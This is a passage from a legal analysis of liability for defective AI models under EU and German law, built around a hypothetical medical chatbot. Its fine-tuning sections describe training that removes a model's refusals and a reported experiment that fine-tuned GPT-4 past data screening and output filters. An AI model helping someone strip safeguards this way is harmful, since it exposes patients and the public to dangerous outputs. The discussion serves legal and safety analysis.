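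The Directive makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by the lack of an update, but it does not oblige anyone to supply updates. The duty to provide security updates is in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products, according to a passage from that Act reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*. Most of the Act applies from December 2027.

A provider that hosts a model clearly keeps control of it, but it is debatable whether a developer of open weights does. The developer's lack of access to other people's copies matters less here than in German criminal law, because control under the Directive depends only on whether the manufacturer can supply updates. Makers of ordinary software have long published new versions that users install themselves, and it would be strange if they lacked control for that reason. A developer that regularly publishes improved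 weights on a page its users know is in a similar position. The better view is that it keeps control in the Directive's sense, although it is not liable for a missing update that it supplied and the user did not install.

The definition of control includes modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open licence allows everyone to modify the model. Taken literally, this would make the Munich company responsible for whatever the small firm did to the model's weights. The recitals suggest a narrower reading, at least for added components. A manufacturer does not consent to a combination merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. German tort law is stricter, since the manufacturer of a motorcycle with holes drilled for accessories has to check those accessories. A court would probably require consent to a particular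 modification, such as a medical version that the Munich company had approved.

The Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, objected that the government's draft of the German Act departed from Article 11 on this point. It argued that the Directive requires the cause of the defect itself to be within the manufacturer's control. This distinction hardly matters for a hosted model, where the provider controls everything. It could decide a case about published weights, because a developer may be able to supply a corrected version but have no influence over someone else's fine-tuning. Article 3 bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than the Directive's, so German courts should follow the Directive's wording in case of doubt.

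### Free software and models released earlier

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exception normally covers non-profit research groups and students who upload small models for fun. It is much broader than the AI Act's exemption, because it removes all liability under the Directive, while the AI Act's exemption removes only some paperwork. If a business builds such a model into its product, the business alone is liable as manufacturer.

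The exception depends on whether the activity is commercial, not on price. A company that gives its product away can still be acting commercially, and so can one that requires personal data in return, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky (2026), writing in *Neue Produkthaftung* from the perspective of a small Austrian business, would not rely on the exception for a free tool on his company's website, though he is not certain. His caution also seems right for most large open-weight models, because their developers often publish them to win customers for a hosted service, which looks commercial.

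The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive covers only products released before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product released on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date.

For a model released earlier, the 1985 directive still applies. It has no rule about control or missing updates, and lawyers dispute whether it covers software at all. A patient would therefore do better to rely on the tort duty to monitor products, which does not depend on the release date and is unaffected by the new Directive.

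Older models can still come under the new rules. Under the recitals, a provider's hosted model that changes substantially, through an update or by continuing to learn, counts as released at the time of the change. A provider that replaces the model behind its chat service every few months will soon have only products covered by the new rules. It is less clear whether a copy downloaded in January 2027 counts as new if the file went online in March 2026. For physical goods, each item counts separately. If courts apply the same rule to downloads, developers who leave old weights online will become liable under the Directive for each new download.

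### Germany is on time, Austria is late

Member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany has done this with a new Product Liability Act. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, written while the law was still a draft, gives 9 December as the date the law takes effect. The old Act capped a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect at 85 million euros. The Directive forbids such caps, which matters for a chatbot that could give millions of people the same bad advice.

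Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and consultation ended on 12 November. By 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

A directive does not normally create duties between private parties until the state has passed its own law. If a model released on 10 December injured an Austrian patient, the patient could therefore not rely on the new rules directly against the model's developer. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for passing its law late. Januschewsky advises Austrian businesses to act as if the new law already applied, since the Directive leaves the legislature little choice about the law's content.

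### Why a regulatory duty does not make a guarantor

Breaking the AI Act can also lead to liability under other laws. Under the Directive, it can help a claimant prove that a product was defective. In German negligence law, a second rule in section 823 of the Civil Code makes anyone who culpably breaks a law meant to protect others pay for the resulting damage. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may well count as such a law, since they protect the health and safety of the people those systems affect. Article 55 is less certain to count, because it deals with large-scale risks, and one wrong answer to one patient may not be a systemic risk.

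Even if Article 55 does not qualify, a breach of it is evidence of carelessness. Sachoulidou similarly expects regulatory standards to help define due care in criminal negligence. The Code of Practice deserves less weight than the statute but more than a company's own safety policy, because outsiders drafted it and several competitors accepted it.

Ibold's distinction between rules that protect life and rules that mainly help to establish facts also applies here. A provider that leaves a known danger to health in place breaks a rule of the first kind, while one that fails to report an incident breaks a rule meant mainly to inform the AI Office. Prosecutors could use the failure to report as evidence that the managers knew of the danger and hid it, but that failure alone would not make the managers responsible for the next injury.

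None of these duties creates a guarantor position. Article 55 requires a company to manage risks to the public or face a fine, but it does not make anyone responsible for a particular patient's injury. In that respect it resembles the German offences of failing to rescue and failing to report a planned crime.

Statutes can create guarantor positions, as family law does for parents, but a parent must protect a particular child. Deriving such a position from Article 55 would also be arbitrary. The managers of a company whose model took slightly more than 10²⁵ operations to train would be guarantors, while the managers of a company whose model fell slightly below that threshold would not, even if both models gave the same patient the same fatal advice.

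The duty to correct or recall a high-risk system is almost the same as what the court in the leather spray case required of the managers. A court can use it to decide what a guarantor had to do, but the basis for making someone a guarantor would still have to be the earlier release or control of the model.

Doing what the regulator asks is not always enough either. After the leather spray judgment, a manager could hardly defend himself by saying he had reported an incident to the AI Office and was waiting for a reply while the chatbot kept giving the same advice.

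### A hosted and an open-weight model compared

Suppose the Munich company releases two models on 11 January 2027. It runs the first on its own servers. It publishes the weights of the second under an open licence, hoping to attract customers for its other services. In June a hospital reports that both models approve a dangerous combination of medicines, and tests confirm it.

If neither model poses a systemic risk, the AI Act requires little. The company must update the information it gives to businesses that use the hosted model, but it need not do so for the open model if the exemption applies. If both models pose a systemic risk, the company must report the incident and reduce the risk for each. It can block the hosted model's dangerous answers, but for the open model it can only publish a correction and warnings. Even a recall order from the Commission would not reach copies that people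 have already downloaded.

The Directive treats the two models more alike. A patient who follows the hosted model's advice in July, while the company is still considering what to do, has a strong claim, because the company controlled the model and knew of the danger. The open model's tendency to give this advice was already in its weights in January, so the defect existed at release and control hardly matters. The company can escape liability only by proving that the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A prosecutor would have to show that a careful developer would have found it. A company that ran all the usual tests could therefore be innocent of any crime and still owe compensation.

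Publishing corrected weights does not end this liability. If an app business ignores them and a patient is harmed in October, the company is not to blame for the missing update, but the copy was defective from the start, and the Directive does not let a manufacturer pay less because someone else also contributed to the damage. The company would have to compensate the patient and could then try to recover some of the money from the app business. Under criminal law, however, its managers would probably have done enough by publishing the correction and a warning. Giving up control of a model may therefore reduce the risk of prosecution, but it does little to reduce a company's liability to injured patients.

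## When a fine-tuner takes over the duty

By the time a downloaded model injures someone, another firm has often trained it further. In the Munich example, the health app ran the version that the small firm had trained on medical conversations, so the Munich company will argue that the small firm is now responsible. Who is responsible varies with the area of law. EU regulators look at how much computing power the small firm used, product liability depends on how far that firm increased the risk, and German prosecutors would look first at who changed the model last.

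### What fine-tuning changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which training adjusts in small steps until the model's answers resemble the training examples. The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it its general abilities, and then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. A fine-tuner continues the training with its own examples. Some fine-tuners adjust all the parameters, while others use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on that runs alongside them.

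Further training can undo the refusals because they depend on the same parameters as everything else the model does. The small firm's conversations were full of direct answers to patients, and a model trained to answer that way also becomes less likely to decline. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe research in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards of models available only through an API. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, add that even minimal training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The fine-tuner knows its own data but may know little about how the developer taught the model to refuse, so it can easily miss the damage.

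Fine-tuning is also cheap, typically costing less than 1 per cent of the original training, according to a study cited by Williams and colleagues. The study looked at ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software, and found that most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training would have. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Any rule about fine-tuners therefore has to work for hobbyists as well as large companies.

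### The Commission's compute threshold

The AI Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

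For many large language models, the Commission approximates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used in training. Suppose the Munich model has 30 billion parameters and the company trained it on 10 trillion tokens. That took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The small firm trained on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, for a total of 150 million tokens. That took about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0015 per cent of the original training compute. To become a provider, the firm would have needed a third of the original compute, 6 × 10²³ operations, which is about 22,000 times what it used.

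If a publicly funded consortium trains the same model on another 4 trillion tokens, in languages that the original hardly covered, the training takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is 40 per cent of the original training, so the consortium becomes a provider. These percentages don't depend on the number of parameters, which is the same in both calculations. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly so that people who modify small models are not at a disadvantage.

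A fine-tuner that cannot find out or estimate the original compute must instead use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the threshold would fall from 6 × 10²³ to about 3.3 × 10²². A firm that fine-tuned the model on 200 billion tokens would be a provider if the Munich company kept its training compute secret, but not if the company published it. It is hard to see why the fine-tuner's duties should depend on whether another company publishes that figure.

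A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has the same advanced capabilities, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

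The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It adds that the guidelines are not binding and do not apply to liability law. The small firm can therefore fall outside the AI Act's duties for model providers and still owe the patient compensation.

### Substantial modification in product liability

Under Article 8 of the new Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market is treated as its manufacturer. The Directive refers to product safety law for what counts as substantial. Hacker and Holweg cite the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, under which a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and it was not made by the end user.

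This definition does not depend on the amount of work. A mechanic who disconnects a car's brakes in ten minutes has substantially modified the car. The small firm's training made the model more dangerous for patients, so the firm would probably be the manufacturer of its version if it acted commercially.

Hacker and Holweg want courts to use the AI Act's concept of substantial modification instead, so that every new provider would automatically be a new manufacturer. Companies would then have only one test to apply. But if courts also adopted the Commission's compute threshold, the small firm would not be the manufacturer of a version it had made dangerous. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result only because they reject compute as the sole test. The AI Act's definition also assumes that the product has gone through a conformity assessment, which the Act requires for high-risk systems but not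 for general-purpose models. Courts would do better to look directly at the change in risk.

A new manufacturer is not liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This rule is easy to apply to a motorcycle with a new exhaust, but ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes billions of parameters, so there may be no unaffected part. A court would have to compare how the model behaves before and after fine-tuning. This is easiest if the fine-tuner trained a separate add-on, because an expert can remove it and test the original model with the same questions.

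### The last person to modify the model

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues analysed a scenario in which a user produces child sexual abuse material with a modified image model. If the original developer modified the model, it remains responsible, whichever version introduced the problem. If a third party did, criminal liability for aiding the user shifts mainly to whoever modified the model last. They reason that the original developer is further removed from the user's crime, which makes its liability harder to establish.

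The result is clearly right if somebody trains an add-on specifically to produce such images, since that person's intent is obvious, but it is too crude as a general rule. Suppose one person strips out a model's safeguards and another then compresses the model so it runs on a laptop. The second person modified the model last and may be guilty of knowingly distributing it, but the first made the crime possible. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues themselves say that courts must consider what each party contributed, which is a better test than the order of events.

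Their finding also applies only to intentional crimes. Distance matters when the charge is aiding, because a distant developer is less likely to have known about a particular misuse and accepted it. For negligent offences, German law does not distinguish between perpetrators and helpers, and everyone whose carelessness contributed to the injury is a perpetrator. If both the Munich company's managers and the small firm's owner were careless about the heart medication, a court could convict all of them of negligent bodily injury. The small firm's owner may become a guarantor by releasing a dangerous version, but this does not by itself end a duty the Munich managers already had.

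### Small changes with serious effects

Suppose someone downloads the Munich model and trains it on a million tokens of examples in which a chatbot complies with criminal requests. The training uses one ten-millionth of the original compute, and afterwards the model refuses almost nothing. That amount of compute is far below the Commission's threshold for becoming a provider. Under the Directive, the person would be a manufacturer if he supplied the model commercially. He would also be the obvious person to charge with aiding anyone who used the model to commit a crime.

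By contrast, the consortium that added new languages is a provider because of the compute it used. But if its version is no more dangerous than the original, it has not substantially modified the product for liability purposes.

The Commission's threshold is defensible for paperwork, since a hobbyist can quickly tell that he has nothing to file. It works badly for the duty to assess danger. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Unless the organisation becomes a provider, nobody has to assess the new version, because the original developer did not make it.

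Hacker and Holweg therefore propose keeping the threshold and adding what they call consequence scanning, a short, structured review of who could be harmed by the change and how. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the review showed a major new risk. Training on well-chosen industrial data would usually be harmless. A firm whose training left out the warning signs of a psychological crisis, so that its chatbot sometimes gave suicidal advice, would become a provider. Anyone who altered the weights to remove refusals would usually become one too. Hacker and Holweg also considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise, but they thought this would overburden small firms.

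The weakness of the proposal is that fine-tuners scan their own training data. A well-meaning firm could find only ordinary medical conversations and conclude that nothing can go wrong, when the risk is that training weakens the model's refusals. The review should at least include asking the model the same dangerous questions before and after training, which even a small firm can afford.

### Whom new rules should bind

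Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three policies, one of which is to regulate the people who modify models. Governments could, for example, make them register, test their versions and report accidents. An authority could then act directly against whoever made a model dangerous. But thousands of people modify models, compliance would cost small firms the most, and many modifiers know too little about the original model to find the risks.

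Governments could also require original developers to guard against dangerous modifications. A developer might have to test how dangerous others could make its model, vet customers before letting them modify it, or prohibit certain changes in its licence. Original developers are fewer and richer than fine-tuners, but they cannot predict every modification and might forbid harmless ones to protect themselves. Under these rules, the authority would also have no power over a fine-tuner who got round the precautions.

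The remaining option is to pass no new rules, clarify how tort law applies and publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with risks that nobody thought to regulate, but the threat of a lawsuit may not make people careful enough. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance and rules for original developers. They would add duties for fine-tuners only where fine-tuners could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

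That condition is most likely to be met when the weights are public, because the developer can no longer vet or monitor anyone. But someone who removes safeguards anonymously will not register with an authority, so rules for fine-tuners would mainly affect careless businesses, which already have a reason to be careful under tort law. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. A sensible start would be a duty to test before and after training, limited to businesses that fine-tune for sensitive uses such as medicine.

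### What the original developer still owes

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) allocates duties among developers, fine-tuners and others according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Under these principles, the allocation depends on where the fault came from.

If the fault was already in the original model, the developer's duty continues. Suppose the Munich model approved a dangerous combination of medicines before anyone fine-tuned it, and the small firm's version inherited the error. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can cause failures in many products at once. The developer should therefore publish corrected weights and warn the firms that build on its model. Once warned, the small firm cannot leave the old version online and blame the developer for the next injury.

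A fine-tuner is mainly responsible for any fault it adds. If the small firm's data included an outdated table of doses, the Munich company had no part in the error and no control over the copy. Under the Directive, the company can argue that the defect did not exist when it released the model. After the three reports of dangerous advice, German tort law still requires it to find out whether its own model contributed. If the cause lies entirely in the small firm's data, the Munich company would do well to tell the firm and the platform. In that case, its managers would hardly be guarantors against a danger they did not create and cannot control.

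Hacker and Holweg suggest running identical tests on both versions to distinguish the two situations. Suppose experts ask each version 1,000 questions about doses. If the original gives 2 dangerous answers and the modified version gives 60, the fine-tuner is responsible. If both give about 60, the original developer is responsible. If the original gives 20 and the modified version gives 60, both contributed, and the patient may be able to claim the full amount from either. They would like developers to voluntarily deposit reference copies of their models, and they want the law to presume that a developer without one was at fault. The original of an open-weight model is usually easy to find, but a hosted model may have changed several times before a case reaches court.

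The comparison is misleading when the fault is that the safeguards were fragile. A model whose refusals disappear after an afternoon of harmless training would pass every test in its original form, so the fine-tuner alone would seem responsible, even though the developer could foresee the loss because researchers have known about it for years. Hacker and Holweg accept that a manufacturer may have to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse. They cite an Ohio ruling that failing to do so can be a design defect, and German rulings that require warnings. They clear the original developer only on the assumption that it no longer controls the model and has instructed users adequately.

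A developer that expects businesses to fine-tune its model should therefore warn them that its refusals may not survive and must be tested again. It could also publish its test questions, along with some of the examples it used to teach the refusals, so that fine-tuners can mix those examples into their own data. If the Munich company gave this warning and the small firm ignored it, the small firm is at fault. If the company kept quiet, both were careless, and the company could not rely on the small firm's free decision, because the firm did not know that it was removing a safeguard.

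Instructions won't stop someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose, so in that case the developer has to meet its duty before release. It has met that duty if it tested the most harmful version others could make and reasonably found the risk tolerable, even if it knew someone would remove the model's refusals.

However, the definition of substantial modification can penalize such a developer for foreseeing misuse. A change is substantial only if the original risk assessment did not foresee it. Read literally, this means that if a developer records in its assessment that people will remove the refusals, those people do not become manufacturers when they do so, and the developer remains the only one. A developer that never considered the possibility would be better off. Courts should read "foresee" as covering changes that the manufacturer planned for and made safe, such as an approved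 upgrade, and not abuses that it merely feared.

### Fine-tuning through the developer's own service

Many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a separate version on its own servers, and the customer uses that version through the API without receiving the weights.

The customer has chosen the data here, but the developer has kept control. According to the European Commission, which of them counts as the modifier depends on the case, and an important factor is who controls the weights. If the developer counts as the modifier, the training is a further stage in the life of its own model, and its existing duties continue. Under the Directive, the customer is unlikely to become the manufacturer, because the modification took place under the developer's control. For the same reason, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that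 the defect arose after release. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' argument for shifting criminal liability does not work here either, since every user request passes through the developer's servers.

The developer can also refuse to train on certain data or withdraw a customer's access later. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring developers to watch for training data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and to cut off customers who use it. They also suggest blocking modifications that take more than, for example, 10 per cent of the original training compute. That limit would do little to protect safeguards, which a customer can remove with far less compute. Screening the data is not enough either, because in one experiment they describe, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to follow harmful instructions and got past both the data inspection and the filters on requests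 and answers.

The developer should therefore test the finished version before the customer can use it. Testing also causes fewer confidentiality problems, because the developer can ask the fine-tuned model about doses without reading a hospital's patient records.

The customer still has duties. Hacker and Holweg think the original developer should test a model's general behaviour, and whoever adapts it should test it for the intended use. But a customer without access to the weights may find it harder to detect and restore lost safeguards, so it depends more on what the developer tells it.

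If the small firm had trained its medical version through the Munich company's service, the company could have asked the 1,000 questions about doses itself. After seeing dangerous answers rise from 2 to 60, it could have refused to activate the version or insisted on a filter. If it had skipped the test, it could still have switched the version off on the day of the first report. If it had left the version running, every later dangerous answer would have been its own act. Its contract with the small firm can settle who does the testing and who pays if something goes wrong, but it cannot reduce the company's duty to the patient, who never signed it.

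## How duties pass to deployers and hosting platforms, and when they end

A duty can also pass to someone who never alters the model, such as a hospital that runs the Munich company's model on its own computers or a hosting platform that distributes it to thousands of people. German courts have developed the rules on how much responsibility passes mostly in cases about trees, icy paths and building sites.

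### Handing over a safety duty

In *V ZR 43/19* (2019), the Bundesgerichtshof explained that people can delegate a safety duty by a clear agreement that makes sure somebody deals with the danger. The original holder then only has to check that the other party does the work. In that case, an association of flat owners had hired a firm to inspect its trees once a year and prune them for safety. The firm reported in January 2016 that the trees were safe, but in May a large branch fell on one owner's parked car. The owner sued the association for 6,650 euros and lost. The owner thought two inspections a year were necessary, but the court considered this mainly a matter for the firm to judge. The association would have been liable only if it should have noticed that it had ordered too little work.

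Whoever takes on the task of preventing harm becomes liable in their own right. DGUV (2008), the umbrella organisation of Germany's public accident insurers, reprints a ruling about a tenant in Berlin who slipped on ice as she left her building. The building's owner had paid a contractor to clear and grit the path for more than ten years. A local law required the city to be told about the arrangement, but nobody had done this for that winter, so the appeal court held that the contractor had no duty. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, because the contractor had in fact taken over the gritting and the owner had relied on her and taken no precautions himself. As with guarantors in criminal law, her duty would have existed even if the contract had been invalid.

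A clause that makes the customer "responsible for safety" therefore does not by itself transfer a duty. Suppose the Munich company and a hospital agree that the hospital's pharmacists will test the model's answers about doses before each update. If the pharmacists do this, the testing becomes the hospital's responsibility, and the company only has to make sure it takes place. But if the company knows that the hospital has no pharmacist available, the arrangement is inadequate and the company remains responsible.

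In *2 StR 418/19* (2021), a case of negligent killing on a large building site, the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that delegating a duty never entirely frees the person who first held it. Similarly, within a business, the supervision required by law includes appointing supervisors, choosing them carefully and monitoring them, according to a statutory rule quoted in TU Dresden teaching material.

### Employees who take on a duty

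A lawyer at Berlin's public street-cleaning company headed both its legal department and its internal audit. The company had mistakenly charged property owners for part of the cost of cleaning streets with no adjoining owners, which the city should have paid. Staff wanted to correct the mistake in the next calculation, but a board member told them to leave it, and the company overcharged the owners by 23 million euros. The lawyer knew about the mistake and took the minutes at the meeting where the supervisory board approved the fees, but he told neither that board nor the chief executive.

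In *5 StR 394/08* (2009), the Bundesgerichtshof upheld his conviction for aiding fraud by omission and his fine of 120 daily rates of 75 euros. His duty did not come from having led the group that made the original mistake, because a new group had since recalculated the fees and the original mistake did not make the new one likely enough to create a duty.

The duty came from the job he had taken on. An employee is a guarantor only if they have actually taken over the task and, normally, the employer has placed special trust in them to protect others. An employment contract alone is not enough. The scope of the duty depends on the purpose of the appointment. Some auditors only protect their own company from losses, and the court doubted that the head of internal audit at a private firm would usually have to protect outsiders. This man had to protect them because his employer was a public body,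 which must charge lawful fees, and his colleagues regarded him as its "legal conscience". The court added that compliance officers, whom companies appoint to prevent offences by their staff, will usually be guarantors.

A head of safety whose job is to keep dangerous models away from the public would probably be a guarantor too, but a researcher who measures error rates for the marketing department probably would not. Rank is not decisive, since the court treated a vehicle workshop employee as a guarantor for defects in a vehicle under his control in *4 StR 669/07* (2008). An engineer on night duty who alone can switch off a chat service could also be a guarantor.

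The Berlin lawyer could have stopped the fraud by telling the chief executive. It is less clear what employees must do if their superiors already know. Kızılırmak reports the view that an employee who has passed the problem up the hierarchy should not be liable for what follows. On another view, a member of a decision-making body who is in the minority must argue for the right decision, report the matter to higher management and, if the danger is serious enough, make it public. The leather spray court left this open. A duty to go public seems right for a board member who knows that patients are being injured, but it would be harsh on a junior engineer who may have seen only part of the evidence.

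The court's point about the fresh calculation implies that if a new team trains the next model from scratch, the old team need not watch over the result. The court would have decided differently if there had been a heightened danger that the new group would adopt the faulty figures without checking them. That danger usually exists when businesses build on a downloaded model, because they copy its faults along with everything else. The original developer can therefore rarely argue that each of these businesses made a fresh decision.

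### Relying on others

In German law, people who share a task may normally assume that the others will do their part. Kızılırmak explains that this principle of reliance began with road traffic. A driver with the right of way may cross a junction at a sensible speed without stopping in case somebody ignores the signs. The courts later extended the principle to other shared work, so an anaesthetist may rely on the surgeon to coordinate with them properly.

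The assumption that others will do their part no longer holds once there are concrete signs that someone is not. People also cannot rely on it if they were careless themselves or if their job is to supervise the others. A chief physician must choose, instruct and organise staff properly before relying on them. Under the 2021 building-site ruling, equals do not have to supervise one another, but they must coordinate their work and share information. The Bundesgerichtshof had already dealt with building firms' duty to inform one another in *4 StR 252/08* (2008), after a building collapsed.

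A developer and a hospital are usually equals, since neither can give the other orders. The developer may assume that the hospital follows the instructions for use, and the hospital may assume that the developer published its test results honestly. If the developer knows that its model gives worse answers late in long conversations and does not tell the hospital, it cannot argue afterwards that the hospital should have found out.

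Kızılırmak gives the example of a car maker that buys its chips from a supplier. Once the car maker has tested the chips reasonably, it may assume that they work, but it may not put the car on the market without inspecting anything. Similarly, a health app business does not have to repeat the developer's safety tests on weapons or hacking, but it does have to test the model on a good number of questions about medicines before patients use it.

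Kızılırmak would allow less reliance on others' work when software is open source, because its many contributors work independently and nobody divides up the tasks. Whoever uses the final system would have to review all of it. A competent engineer can realistically do this for program code, but nobody can check billions of parameters one by one. For open-weight models, the rule makes sense only as a duty to test the model thoroughly for its intended use.

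Kızılırmak also considers whether people may rely on the machine itself. It is reasonable to expect a system that has always worked to keep working, but people must still use their own judgment. Their reliance is no longer justified once the manufacturer issues a warning, the press reports problems or the system behaves oddly. A developer's warning therefore changes the deployer's legal position. A hospital that trusted the model may have done nothing wrong before the warning, but it is careless if it carries on unchanged afterwards.

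### Deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act sets out some of these duties, but it uses "deployer" more narrowly than people usually do, to mean a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its professional work. A business that builds a model into an app and sells the app under its own name is instead the provider of a new AI system. If that system is high-risk, the business has a provider's duties from the start.

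Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and monitor how the system performs. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health or safety, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. Under the 2026 amendments, these rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

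The reports also matter for the developer's liability. The leather spray managers had to act because injury reports reached their company, and Article 26 means that providers will regularly receive such reports. A hospital that reports an injury meets its own reporting duty and also makes the provider aware of the injury.

Article 25 names three ways in which somebody else becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

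- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A clinic chain might do this with a triage system it has bought, which sorts emergency patients by urgency.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This happens if a hospital uses the Munich company's general chat service for triage.

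Only the second way involves the technical changes that turn a fine-tuner into a manufacturer. In the third, the hospital may have written only a page of instructions for the chatbot.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider information, reasonable technical access and other help. The original provider can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a ban therefore has a legal effect under the AI Act that it largely lacks in criminal law, but it does not settle the developer's liability in tort. If the Munich company sees in its logs that the hospital has been using the chat service for weeks to sort patients, it can no longer assume that the hospital respects the ban.

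### Hosting platforms and the copies that remain

People can download a model only because a hosting platform stores the file, although the platform neither trains the model nor uses it to advise patients. Merely running infrastructure can create a safety duty. In *Haftung für die Verletzung von Auswahl- und Überwachungspflichten gemäß § 823 BGB* (2020), the appeal court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) held that a rail network operator owes such a duty at the stops on its network, even though other companies run the trains, because rail traffic works only if the operator and those companies cooperate.

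In 2023, platforms hosting AI models still had little legal guidance. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face set its own rules, treated certain models as content to moderate and promoted licences as a means of control. The article argues that models are tools, so the usual debate about free expression and public safety does not cover what they do after people download them.

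The EU's Digital Services Act now gives platforms clearer duties, but it still treats a model largely as content. Under Article 16, a platform must let anyone report illegal content easily. If a careful platform could recognise the illegality from the report without a detailed legal examination, it counts as knowing about the content and can lose its protection from liability. For example, if someone reports an add-on that its uploader advertises for making sexual images of a named actress, the platform must take it down quickly. If a doctor reports that a medical model recommends dangerous doses in 6 per cent of cases, the platform's duty is much less certain, because bad advice is not obviously illegal and the platform cannot judge the claim without running tests. A careful platform would still show the doctor's warning on the model's page, since this is easy to do.

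A platform's duty covers the copies on its own servers. The platform can find identical copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but a compressed or slightly altered version has a different fingerprint. Uploaders often name the original model on the page, which helps the platform find these versions if the uploader was honest. Copies on another site become that site's responsibility when it receives its own notice, so a developer or a victim has to notify each platform separately.

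According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Meta sent copyright takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. Copyright is also a weak tool for removing these copies because it may not protect model weights.

Tse and colleagues think that platforms and deployers are the main places where a published model can still be controlled, and that user identity checks and monitoring would have to move there. Identity checks by platforms would make sense for the most capable models, but requiring a passport for every small research model would drive people to sites without checks. Monitoring is a job for deployers, because a platform can see who downloads a file but not what happens to it afterwards.

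### What a contract can shift

Developers try to pass on responsibility through licences, terms of use and indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses). These apply only between the parties that agree to them. Suppose the app business has promised to reimburse the Munich company for all claims over medical advice, and a court orders the company to pay an injured patient 300,000 euros. The company must pay the patient in full, whether or not the app business can reimburse it. If the app business has only 50,000 euros left, the Munich company bears the other 250,000.

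Under the new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that company. The small firm that fine-tuned the Munich model could ask the app business for such a clause if the firm was small enough when it released its version. The patient could still sue the firm.

A contract can also give victims additional rights. The Bundesgerichtshof thought that the tenant who slipped on the ice might have a claim under the contract between the owner and the contractor, because that contract was meant to give tenants safe access to their home. If the Munich company contracts with a hospital to filter dangerous answers about doses, the patients are in a similar position to the tenants. But an agreement cannot move a criminal conviction from one manager to another.

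Licences for published weights are weaker than ordinary contracts. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports doubts about whether developers can enforce these licences, since they usually rest on copyright. Someone who receives a model under such a licence need not enforce its conditions against the next recipient, and on one view the developer cannot sue that next recipient either. Tse and colleagues add that re-uploaded versions often lose the original restrictions. A licence can also only ban uses that somebody foresaw, and *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) considers it virtually impossible for contributors to know in advance what they will want to forbid.

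Businesses will probably obey these licences anyway, because breaking them is a legal risk. A developer that bans medical use may therefore rely on reputable firms to respect the ban, until it learns that a firm is ignoring it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better documentation and licence terms for developers and platforms, but concedes that these cannot work without ways to detect misuse and enforce the rules.

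### When a duty ends

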